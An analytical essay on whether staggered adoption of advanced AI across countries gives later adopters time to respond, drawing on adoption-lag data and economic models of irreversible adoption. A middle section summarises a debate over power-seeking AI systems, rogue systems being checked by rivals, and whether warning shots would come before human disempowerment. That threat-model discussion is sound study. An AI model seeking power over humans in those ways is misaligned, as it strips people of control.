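# Whether uneven adoption of advanced AI across countries would give other nations time to respond

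## The argument and the terms it needs

New technologies have usually reached some countries years before others. Some people expect the same of advanced AI, meaning systems good enough to take over large parts of skilled work, and find this reassuring. If a few countries come to depend on such systems well before the rest, the others can watch what goes wrong there and pass laws before the same trouble reaches them. If a new system instead comes into heavy use almost everywhere within a few months, no country can learn from an earlier adopter.

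Put that way, the idea sounds like a single claim. It is six claims and a conclusion:

1. Countries come to depend on advanced AI at clearly different times.
2. The harms show first in the countries that adopt early, and people notice them there.
3. Countries that adopt later draw the right lesson from what they see.
4. Their governments can act on that lesson, and do.
5. Action by a national government protects that government's own country.
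6. All of this happens before the harm compounds.

Therefore, uneven adoption gives other nations time to respond.

The argument works only if all six premises hold. If Spain came to depend on some system ten years after South Korea, but nobody in South Korea ever traced the resulting harm to its cause, the delay would not help Spain. A reader who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated the six as independent, would give the conclusion about a 26 per cent chance.

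That figure may well be too low, because the premises are correlated. For example, a government that hears of a harm early also has longer to act on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general problem in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). People who multiply the probabilities of a list of premises may fail to assume the earlier ones are true when they judge the later ones. A premise can also hold for one kind of harm and fail for another, so it is better to test the argument separately for each kind than to rely on a single figure.

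### Deployment, adoption and intensity of use

*Deployment* is a developer's decision to make a system available for real use. *Adoption* happens when people, firms or governments in a country begin to use a system that is available to them. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Suppose a program that listens to a doctor's appointments and writes up the patient's record goes on sale in sixty countries at once, and clinics in Peru start using it three years after clinics in Norway. Peru's adoption lag is then three years longer than Norway's.

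*Intensity of use* is how much a country uses a technology once it has adopted it. Most of the harm a country does to itself with a technology depends on this intensity. One clinic may use an AI program for an occasional referral letter, while another has it write every record and no longer employs anyone who could do the job by hand. If the program invents a diagnosis once in a thousand records, that is a nuisance in the first clinic but a serious danger in the second.

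A rollout is *staggered* if countries come to depend on the AI system at clearly different times, and *simultaneous* if most of them do so within the same few months. Dependence takes both adoption and a fair amount of use, so a release on the same day in sixty countries does little to show which kind of rollout will follow. Even two countries that adopt the system in the same year might reach heavy dependence a decade apart.

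How a system is deployed affects whether it can be withdrawn. A developer that runs a system on its own computers can switch it off for everybody, but it cannot recall copies of an *open-weight model*, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Lead time, response time and the point of no return

*Lead time*, or L, is the time between the start of a harm in the first country and comparable exposure in a later one. *Response time*, or R, is the time a government needs to notice the harm, decide what to do and put the measure into force:

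R = noticing + deciding + enforcing

Both clocks start when the harm starts, which may be long before anyone knows about it. If the Norwegian program begins to invent diagnoses in January and an auditor catches it in November, Peru's government has lost ten months of its response time before it can begin deciding what to do. Peru may then decide faster than Norway did, because it can copy Norway's rule. Political scientists call this spread of a rule or measure from one government to others *policy diffusion*. Copying a rule helps little with enforcement, though, since Peru still needs its own inspectors.

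L and R both vary with the harm and the country, so the argument could hold for Peru but not for Chile. For the first adopter, L is always zero, so uneven adoption gives that country no time to respond.

What the argument requires depends on how the harm travels. Take first a harm that arises only from a country's own use, such as the invented diagnoses. Here the condition is

R < L

A later country is safe if it can notice the harm, decide on a response and enforce it before its exposure catches up with the first country's. A late response matters more if the harm is a *compounding harm*, one that feeds on itself or becomes harder to undo the longer it runs. If Peru bans a faulty program a year late, it has a year of faulty records. But if its clinics have by then dismissed everyone who could keep records by hand, Peru may be unable to enforce the ban at all.

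A government can lengthen L by holding back adoption at home, but doing so carries risks. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, lists economic and military decline through slow or inadequate adoption as a risk. It also lists the gradual displacement of human decision-makers through excessive adoption.

Cyberattacks by rogue actors are on that list too, and they belong to a different class. A hospital that has never bought an AI system can still lose its patient records to criminals abroad who use one. This is *spillover*: harm that reaches a country because of AI use elsewhere, whatever that country has adopted itself. Peru's three extra years are no use against it. Let T be the time from the start of such a harm to the point of no return, after which no response can bring the harm back under control. The condition is then

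R(world) < T

The second condition does not include L. R(world) is the response time of the governments that can together stop the harm at its source. If ten governments have to act, R(world) is the response time of the slowest. In one respect, this makes the second condition harder to meet than the first, because a well-run country can shorten its own R but can do little about any other country's.

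### Slow diffusion and its critics

The best-known argument that societies will have time comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they regard both of those as transformative. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its large effects will come slowly, "on the timescale of decades," as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the thesis. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the same timescale for transformative effects: "Over decades."

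Narayanan and Kapoor argue that methods, applications and adoption each move at their own speed, and that adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change their habits. Much of their evidence concerns how intensively people use AI. In a survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, reaching 40 per cent of adults within two years, compared with 20 per cent within three years for the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. If hours are counted, they think it quite possible that generative AI has spread more slowly.

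In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply that reprints these passages at length, the Substack writer oliviahelens finds the choice of yardstick convenient. The reply compares AI with social media, search engines and the smartphone, all of which took off within years. It also objects that the survey leaves out use by companies and probably misses the heaviest individual users. Its deeper complaint is that the slowness of institutions tells us nothing about the technology, and that a change can come slowly and still differ in kind from every earlier one. On this view, AI does some of the thinking, whereas previous inventions helped people think.

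*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their arguments about slow institutional absorption "fine" and allows that they might be completely right about diffusion. It mostly disputes what AI is and where it will end up, possibly fifty years from now. The smaller disagreement, over whether the transition will take years or decades, is the one that matters for whether governments have time to respond. A law that takes several years to pass can be in place well before a thirty-year transition ends, but not before the end of one as fast as the adoption of smartphones.

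Other critics directly dispute how much time there would be. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay, involving the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that lists governments having too little time to grapple with policy among the dangers of a race to superintelligence. The essay proposes an international deal with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. This is meant to delay T and does not rely on L.

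Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would not follow that adoption is staggered across countries. Their survey covers one country, and slow diffusion within an economy is different from a gap between economies. If every country took thirty years to absorb AI but all of them started together, L would be close to zero despite the slow diffusion. L would be large if each country took only two years but they started a decade apart.

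Slow diffusion and staggered adoption also help in different ways. Slow diffusion gives every government more time, including the first adopter's, because harm builds up gradually within each country. Anyone fully convinced that diffusion will be slow has less need for the argument from uneven adoption. Staggered adoption helps only the countries that adopt later. The two can also conflict in practice. Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and to promote diffusion, but a late-adopting country that promoted diffusion would shorten its own lead time.

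Narayanan and Kapoor do give one good reason to value a forerunner. In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from how people interact with it, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions and the delusions that the press calls "AI psychosis" surprised most observers. They judged that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized. If forecasts are this poor, a country can learn things from another country's experience that it could not have foreseen.

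The same view also leaves governments less time to respond. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes the essay to imply that safety laws against the catastrophic harms of very advanced AI would be premature today because they would aim at the wrong targets. A government that accepts this has to notice the harm, decide how to respond and enforce its decision after the harm has begun. Legislating in advance may let a government make some of those decisions early, at the risk of making the wrong ones.

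### The nearest thing to a direct statement

Nobody seems to have published the argument from uneven adoption in full. The six premises are a reconstruction from claims that different people hold, and a defender might word some of them differently. The obvious people to check for a fuller version are those who have had to explain why they expect AI disasters to stop short of catastrophe.

A convenient collection of such people exists. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that AI systems with badly chosen objectives might seek power over humans. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then asked a range of experts for comments, which he gathered with some of his own answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

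Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, comes closest to this argument. He expects dangerous systems to appear in a world of rival powers, each with capable AI, and he expects the rivals to keep any rogue system in check. He finds it particularly implausible that all the world's militaries would put the same or very similar systems in charge, for instance, that China would adopt American ones. He can imagine a *warning shot*, an alarming but survivable early failure, after which people shut the system down and agree to a moratorium while safer AI helps them look for a solution. He also thinks governments err on the side of caution with new technology, citing the suspension of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects and the fact that no country ran human challenge trials in 2020.

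Aschenbrenner writes a good deal about national differences, early warning and governments that act, but the argument depends on variety among the systems that rivals use. Rivals can check one another because their systems differ, and they could do that just as well if they had all adopted in the same month. The argument from uneven adoption relies on a different mechanism, in which a late adopter watches an early one.

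Carlsmith's replies, in the same document, therefore count more against one mechanism than the other. He first says that the failures may be correlated. If nobody knows how to build systems that do not seek power, everyone who builds advanced systems will build unsafe ones, whichever country they are in. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, but it partly helps a late adopter, because the more alike the systems are, the better the early countries' troubles predict its own.

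Carlsmith's second reply weakens both premises. To frighten the world into a moratorium on a profitable and powerful industry, a system would have to be dangerous, yet too weak to succeed at what it was attempting. Carlsmith suspects that this range is narrow. Lesser failures may go uncorrected, like many problems the world already lives with. He also doubts that people are usually cautious, and points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, by another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, restates a related worry from the report, that the systems preceding a dangerous one may not raise clear enough "red flags". In that case the second premise fails, and a long lead time does not help.

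Much of the disagreement appears to be about correction. The firm Good Judgment later put Carlsmith's premises to a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and Carlsmith reports their figures beside his own. Multiplying his original estimates gives about a 14 per cent chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and multiplying theirs gives about 10 per cent. They differ much more on whether damage on that scale would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which he gave a 40 per cent chance and they gave 5 per cent.

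The superforecasters mostly expect someone to stop the process once it has started. Their estimates don't show who would stop it, or whether it matters that some countries adopted later than others. Carlsmith shifted his own estimate only slightly toward theirs, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him and partly because their record on questions this far ahead is less proven.

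## What a staggered rollout is worth compared with a simultaneous one

Adopting AI later helps a country only if it can do something useful with the delay. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, usually for firms deciding when to invest, and since 2023 several have applied this work to AI. Their answers depend on whether a country could undo its adoption and whether it would learn anything while it waited.

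### Waiting, in numbers

Suppose Peru is deciding whether to put the record-writing program into all its clinics. There are two periods of a few years each. The program brings a benefit of 10 in each period the clinics use it, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw that does harm worth 40 per period. On average, a period of use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, so Peru would adopt the program if it had to decide once and for all.

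Now suppose that Peru cannot undo its adoption, because the clinics dismiss everyone who could keep records by hand. If it adopts at once, it can expect 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If it waits one period and learns in the meantime whether the program is flawed, it will adopt only a sound one. It then has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 8 on average. Peru gives up the first period's benefits by waiting but still ends up 4 better off. Economists call this gain an *option value*. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since all these figures are averages.

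The result changes if Peru can switch back. It can then adopt at once, expect 2 in the first period, and drop the program if the flaw is discovered, which makes the second period worth 8 and the total 10. The result also changes if nobody can discover the flaw without using the program. Peru then learns nothing by waiting and has only one period of use left, worth 2.

| | The truth comes out with time | The truth comes out only through Peru's own use |
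|---|---|---|
| Peru cannot switch back | adopt now: 4; wait: 8 | adopt now: 4; wait: 2 |
| Peru can switch back | adopt now: 10; wait: 8 | adopt now: 10; wait: 2 |

With these numbers, waiting is better in only one of the four cases. Much of economists' disagreement about the pace of AI adoption is over which column AI belongs in.

### Why adoption might need to be gradual

The most developed argument for going slowly is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). They model an economy of many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may lead to a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

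| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Q(old), Q(new) | quality of each technology | equal at the start |
| g(old), g(new) | yearly growth in quality | 2% for the old; 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| α | how well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
| δ | yearly damage in a sector after a disaster, as a multiple of Q(new) | from 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| μ | belief that a disaster will ever come | 20% at the start |
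| λ | yearly rate at which a disaster arrives, if one is coming | 0.05, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| ρ | yearly rate at which people discount the future | 4% |

A sector produces Q(old) with the old technology and α × Q(new) with the new one. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. The belief μ falls at the rate

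λ × μ × (1 − μ)

With the values in the table, it drops from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after twenty quiet years and about 3 per cent after forty.

Acemoglu and Lensman then ask when a planner who counts all output and all damage should let a sector switch. The answer is as soon as

α × Q(new) − Q(old) > μ × λ × η × [ Q(old) / (ρ − g(old)) + (δ − α) × Q(new) / (ρ − g(new)) ]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains today. On the right, μ × λ is the chance per year that a disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses each year from then on: the output of the old technology, to which it would otherwise have returned, plus any damage that exceeds the new technology's own output. Dividing by ρ − g converts this growing yearly loss into a present value.

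At the start the two technologies are equally good, so the left side is zero and no sector should switch. As years pass without a disaster, the new technology becomes better than the old one and μ falls. The sectors with the least potential damage switch first, followed by the more dangerous ones. If all sectors switched on the first day and a disaster came, half would be stuck with the new technology.

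Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Their condition also gives the approximate dates of the earlier stages:

| Years until adoption by | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| the safest sector | 18 | 9 |
| half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| every sector | 43 | 59 |

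A technology that improves faster is worth trying sooner where it can do little damage, but the most dangerous sectors should wait about 16 years longer for it. One reason is that damage is proportional to Q(new), so faster improvement also makes the technology more harmful faster. The other is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the total comes from the distant future, so a delay of a few years reduces it only a little.

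The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, reran the example with damage fixed at its starting size. Optimal adoption then came much sooner, and faster growth sped it up. They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with capability. That seems right for cyberattacks but is less obvious for invented diagnoses, since a better program might well produce fewer of them. Faster growth also makes faster adoption optimal in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output.

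The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight. The starting belief of 20 per cent, for example, comes simply from doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to account for lesser disasters. The model's condition is more useful. It implies that a small chance of disaster can justify a long wait if η is high, but that nothing justifies waiting if η is zero.

### What if people learn only by using it?

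In this model, λ is a constant, so society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a model on the opposite assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner's chance of discovering an existing harm during the first period equals x, so the planner learns nothing if nobody adopts AI.

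Let s be the chance that one period reveals a harm that really exists. After a period with no bad news, the belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − s) / [ μ(1 − s) + (1 − μ) ]

Gans uses this formula for both models. To represent Acemoglu and Lensman's, he holds s fixed, which he calls "lab learning". In his own, s = x. The two models therefore differ on whether a country that uses no AI can still find out that AI is harmful.

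If the country can switch back, s = x makes speed attractive. Leaving out discounting, the planner should adopt fully and at once whenever

μ ≤ 2b / (d + b)

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof require a plus.) With Peru's numbers, the limit is 40 per cent, well above the 20 per cent chance of a flaw. If the flaw did harm worth 55 per period, Peru would expect to lose 1 in the first period. It should still go ahead, because what it learned would make the second period worth 8.

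If Peru cannot switch back, Gans's payoffs imply that it should adopt in two-thirds of its clinics, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for adopting everywhere and 2 for waiting. If the harm were 55, a government that could learn nothing would stay out, but one that learns through use should start with about 44 per cent of its clinics. The possibility of learning therefore makes an optimistic government more cautious, and it can lead a pessimistic one to adopt in some clinics when it would otherwise have adopted in none.

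Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when test conditions resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. His example is education, where generative AI may discourage students by undermining assessment but may also offer new, more personal ways to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting support this view.

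Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as their example of a change that may be impossible to reverse, even after evidence shows that language models harm learning. If both descriptions are right, schools belong in the top right cell of Peru's table, because a country has to use the technology to find out whether it is harmful and may then be unable to stop.

Gans's case for speed also has a weak point, because his model assumes that full adoption is certain to reveal a harm within one period. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors, might take much longer to show. A country that rushed to adopt AI would then be exposed to such a harm without quickly learning about it.

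### Testing on a few before releasing to all

Learning from the real use of AI does not require everyone to use it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends running small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing development. The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles have worked out how a regulator should run such an experiment.

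Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. If a system's expected benefits exceed its expected harm, the regulator lets the developer release it to everyone at once. Otherwise, the regulator allows a test on a limited number of users and, after seeing the results, either permits general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Larger tests are more likely to produce useful information, but each extra user raises that likelihood by less than the one before. Useful information becomes certain at a threshold number of users, κ, and a larger test would only expose more people to possible harm.

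A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for any harm they cause also works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks. But a developer that thinks the risks are negligible expects to pay almost nothing and goes ahead anyway. The regulator could charge a tax in advance and adjust it for the developer's optimism, but only the developer knows how optimistic it is, and it would feign pessimism to pay less.

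Financial regulators have run restricted trials of this kind, known as regulatory sandboxes, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026.

For a release that nobody can reverse, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy reduces to a single decision to allow the system or forbid it. This does not contradict Acemoglu and Lensman, for whom irreversibility is the main reason to go slowly, because Guerreiro and colleagues get their result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any value in waiting. A trial may be irreversible for the 10,000 people who take part and still leave everyone else free to refuse, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot keep it to a test group.

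### From one country to many

All three models have one economy and one regulator or planner. None of the papers proves that its results extend to many countries, so applying them there is an inference.

Suppose Norway adopts the record-writing program and Peru waits. Norway learns about the program by using it, as Gans describes. Peru now learns about it without using it, as Acemoglu and Lensman describe, so Norway's adoption moves Peru from the right-hand column of the table to the left. For Peru, it hardly matters which of the two models is right about how people discover harm.

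If neither country can switch back, adopting together is worth 4 to each, or 8 in all. If Norway adopts first and Peru waits, Norway gets 4 and Peru gets 8, or 12 in all. If both can switch back, adopting together is worth 10 to each, or 20 in all, while a staggered rollout is worth 10 to Norway and 8 to Peru, or 18 in all. A staggered rollout is therefore valuable mainly when adoption is hard to undo. When it is easy to undo, Peru might as well adopt at once and stop if something goes wrong, unless it expects a loss in the first period.

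The figure of 8 assumes that Norway is certain to find the flaw. If Norway finds it with probability s, waiting is worth 2 + 6s to Peru, which is better than adopting at once only if s is greater than 1/3. The figure also assumes that the program fails in Peru for the same reasons as in Norway. Peru would learn little from a fault in how the program handles Norwegian speech. And if the harm crosses borders, Peru suffers some of it while it waits.

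In Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, a regulator chooses the size of the test group and can hold everybody else back until it sees the results. In a staggered rollout that starts with Norway, nobody does any of this. Norway's population may be far below κ for a rare harm, and no one obliges Norway to collect good evidence or share it.

### Who goes first?

Norway takes the risk that reveals the flaw but gains nothing when Peru waits and benefits from what it learns. If Norway can also wait, it has the same reason to do so, and if every country waits, none of them learns. Gans mentions this problem briefly, writing that countries can learn from AI policies pursued elsewhere, but that such spillovers tend to lead to too little learning.

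If neither country can switch back, each wants to do the opposite of the other. When Peru expects Norway to adopt, waiting is worth 8 to Peru and adopting is worth 4. When it expects Norway to wait, adopting is still worth 4, but waiting is worth only 2. Norway faces the same choice. If they choose separately and have no way to agree on who leads, the only symmetric equilibrium has each adopting with a one-in-three chance, which leaves a 44 per cent chance that both wait.

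Adding countries makes matters worse, because each can rely on more others to adopt. With ten identical countries, each has about a 4 per cent chance of adopting, and the chance that none does rises to about 64 per cent.

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale (1994) modelled firms that do not know how many others have an opportunity to invest. The more firms that have one, the better the investment is likely to be, so a firm that waits can learn from how many others go ahead. But if few do, those still waiting may take it as bad news, and investment may stop altogether even though it would have been profitable. Something similar could happen with governments that see what other governments do but have no evidence about the results.

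Political scientists and economists have found related problems inside federations, where one state can copy another's successful law. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model districts with different preferences that choose whether to try a new policy and which one to try. The districts would all benefit from trying similar policies, because each could then use the other's results. Instead, they choose policies that differ too much, to discourage their neighbours from waiting for results rather than experimenting themselves. Callander and Harstad suggest that a central government should let the districts experiment first and then impose a common policy. Districts would then compete to have their own policy chosen, which would give them a reason to experiment and to pick something the others might accept. Norway and Peru have no shared central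 government that could do this, though the European Union might do it for its members.

Governments that appear to learn from each other may not be doing so. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn from one another's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. Both can produce the gradual spread of a policy that researchers often take as evidence of learning from others. If Peru bans the program two years after Norway, it may have studied Norway's experience or reached the same conclusion by itself.

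The free-rider problem seems rather weak as a theory of AI adoption, and there is little danger that no country will try advanced AI. Most people and firms that take up AI do so because they find it useful, without waiting for a government to decide who should take the risk. Some governments also want to be first for reasons of trade or military power. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage, and a country whose AI use harms its neighbours has the same incentive to adopt too early.

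The problem is more serious for evidence. Norway's clinics may adopt the program to save money, but auditing their records costs money, and much of the benefit goes to countries that have not adopted yet. Publishing the results may also embarrass the government that approved the program. An early adopter is therefore likely to use the program a lot but measure its results too little, which lowers s. In the example, waiting is not worthwhile for Peru if s falls below one in three.

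### When everyone adopts at once

In a simultaneous rollout, a flaw in the program strikes every country at once.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

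The company's response time (R) was 78 minutes, which is extraordinarily short, but the lead time (L) was close to zero. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes escaped only because they were late to update. CrowdStrike later promised to send out such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines.

The case is a limited guide to AI, partly because the crash was not self-reinforcing. It was also obvious, whereas a diagnosis invented by an AI system may stay in a patient's record for years. A less visible fault in a widely used AI system could spread just as quickly and do damage for much longer before anyone thought of withdrawing the system.

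Adopting the same system at the same time also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose ten countries each use a different program, and each program has a separate 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. On average one country gets into trouble, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program, the average is still one, but there is now a 10 per cent chance that all ten are in trouble together. This would make no difference in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where damage adds up, but it may matter a great deal in reality, because a country in trouble might need to borrow staff or buy a replacement from one that is not.

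Even in a staggered rollout, ten countries that adopt the same flawed program will all end up with the flaw if nobody notices it. Variety among the programs would help, as in Aschenbrenner's argument about rival powers.

### The case for adopting together

Adopting together brings the benefits sooner and also produces more evidence. Suppose the program causes a serious injury to one patient in 50,000 each year. If Norway adopts it alone and has 500,000 such patients, it will see about ten injuries a year, which are easy to miss among ordinary medical errors. If the whole world adopts it and has 500 million, there will be about 10,000. In Guerreiro and colleagues' terms, κ for this harm may be larger than Norway, in which case Norway's experience won't become reliable however long Peru waits. Countries that adopt together can also try different safeguards and compare them straight away.

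To use this evidence, though, countries have to record injuries in similar ways and share the records. A simultaneous rollout also leaves no group of non-adopting countries for comparison. If test scores fall in Norway after its schools take up AI and hold steady in Peru, where schools have not, AI becomes a plausible cause. If both countries adopt in the same year and scores fall in both, the cause could be AI, smartphones or anything else that changed at the same time. Staggered adoption is therefore better for detecting slow changes in a whole population, although rare injuries that doctors can trace to the program are easier to detect when countries adopt together.

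Adopting together may also give governments a shared motive to act. In a staggered rollout, the country harmed first also has the most firms and workers who depend on the technology. The other countries have no victims yet and little reason to put political effort into the problem. If the harm reaches every country in the same year, governments face similar complaints at home and should find it easier to reach an agreement. They might still disagree about who should pay for it, or each might hope another moves first.

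This motive to cooperate matters most for spillover, where lead time doesn't protect countries. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals in every country at once, all governments have a reason to cooperate. If the attacks fall mainly on a few countries for the first three years, the others may not think the problem is urgent, and R(world) will include the time it takes to persuade them.

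## How far apart countries are in adopting AI

The argument's first premise is that countries come to depend on advanced AI at clearly different times. Economists have measured how far apart countries were in adopting the telephone, the car and the internet, which gives some idea of what to expect. The direct evidence on AI covers only the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of it measures how many people have used a chatbot, and a country can have many chatbot users without depending on AI.

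### How economists measure the gap

In 1994 Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, a *usage lag* of 14 years. The example comes from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks.

A usage lag can have two causes. Vietnam may have had few computers in 1994 because the first ones arrived late, or because they arrived early and few people bought them. To separate the adoption lag from the intensity of use, economists fit a curve to each country's use of each technology:

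y = β1 + β2 × t + β3 × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. A country that uses the technology less intensively has a similar but lower curve, with a smaller β1. An economist can therefore estimate when computers reached Vietnam without a record of the first purchase.

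*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later refined the method and found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how long they took to adopt technologies but widened in how intensively they used them.

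Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average lag of 41 years. They report in their summary that lags fell from 50 years (before 1950) to 15 years (after 2000). The 15-year figure seems inconsistent with their own estimates of 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G, the only technologies in the sample invented since 2000.

The lead time, L, depends on the gap between early and late countries, so it can be short even when the average lag is long. This gap can be calculated from Fink and colleagues' estimates. In this table, a tenth of countries had a lag no longer than the "early" figure, and a tenth had a lag at least as long as the "late" figure.

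| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Early country | Late country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 92 | 91 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 71 | 52 |
| Car | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 66 | 54 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 3G network | 2001 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
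| 4G network | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

Countries that adopted the telephone late could have observed early adopters for most of a century. For the computer and later communication technologies, the gap between early and late adopters is five to eight years, with no clear trend.

These estimates are rough. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 per cent of their country–technology pairs, dropping those whose estimates were imprecise or put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Even among those they kept, about one in ten has 4G arriving at least a year too early. An error of a year or two hardly matters for the telephone, but for 4G it may be as large as the lag.

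Intensity of use has not caught up in the same way. On average, developing economies use a technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. Estimates for individual technologies imply about 24 per cent for cars, 50 per cent for personal computers and 44 per cent for the internet. Mobile networks seem to be an exception, at 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G, but those figures count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

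A chatbot needs only an internet connection and a phone or computer, with no new infrastructure to build, so its adoption lag should be closer to 4G's than to the telephone's. But the results for the internet suggest that heavy use may come much later. If so, most of any lead time for AI would come from differences in how heavily countries use it.

### Available, tried and relied on

News reports about an AI "gap" between countries may refer to differences in when a product becomes available, how many people have tried it, or how much institutions depend on it.

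Gaps in availability have mostly been short. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it four weeks later. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain that same March, but not to those in the European Union until July. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU around the beginning of April 2025. Meta's AI assistant took longest, reaching the United States in September 2023 and the EU in March 2025, about 18 months later. European privacy or competition rules played a part in all four cases.

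These delays seem to have had little effect on how many people use AI. The United States got Bard, Apple's features and Meta's assistant first and France got them late, yet in early 2026 a much larger share of people used AI in France. People who can't get one chatbot can usually get another, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model.

A product may also be available in a country but work badly in its language. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares OpenAI's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent in English but only 50 per cent in Japanese. By August 2024, GPT-4o scored 80 per cent in Japanese. Japanese speakers waited at most 17 months for a model that scored higher in Japanese than GPT-3.5 Turbo had in English. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored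 slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Microsoft links the rapid growth of AI use in Japan and South Korea partly to such improvements.

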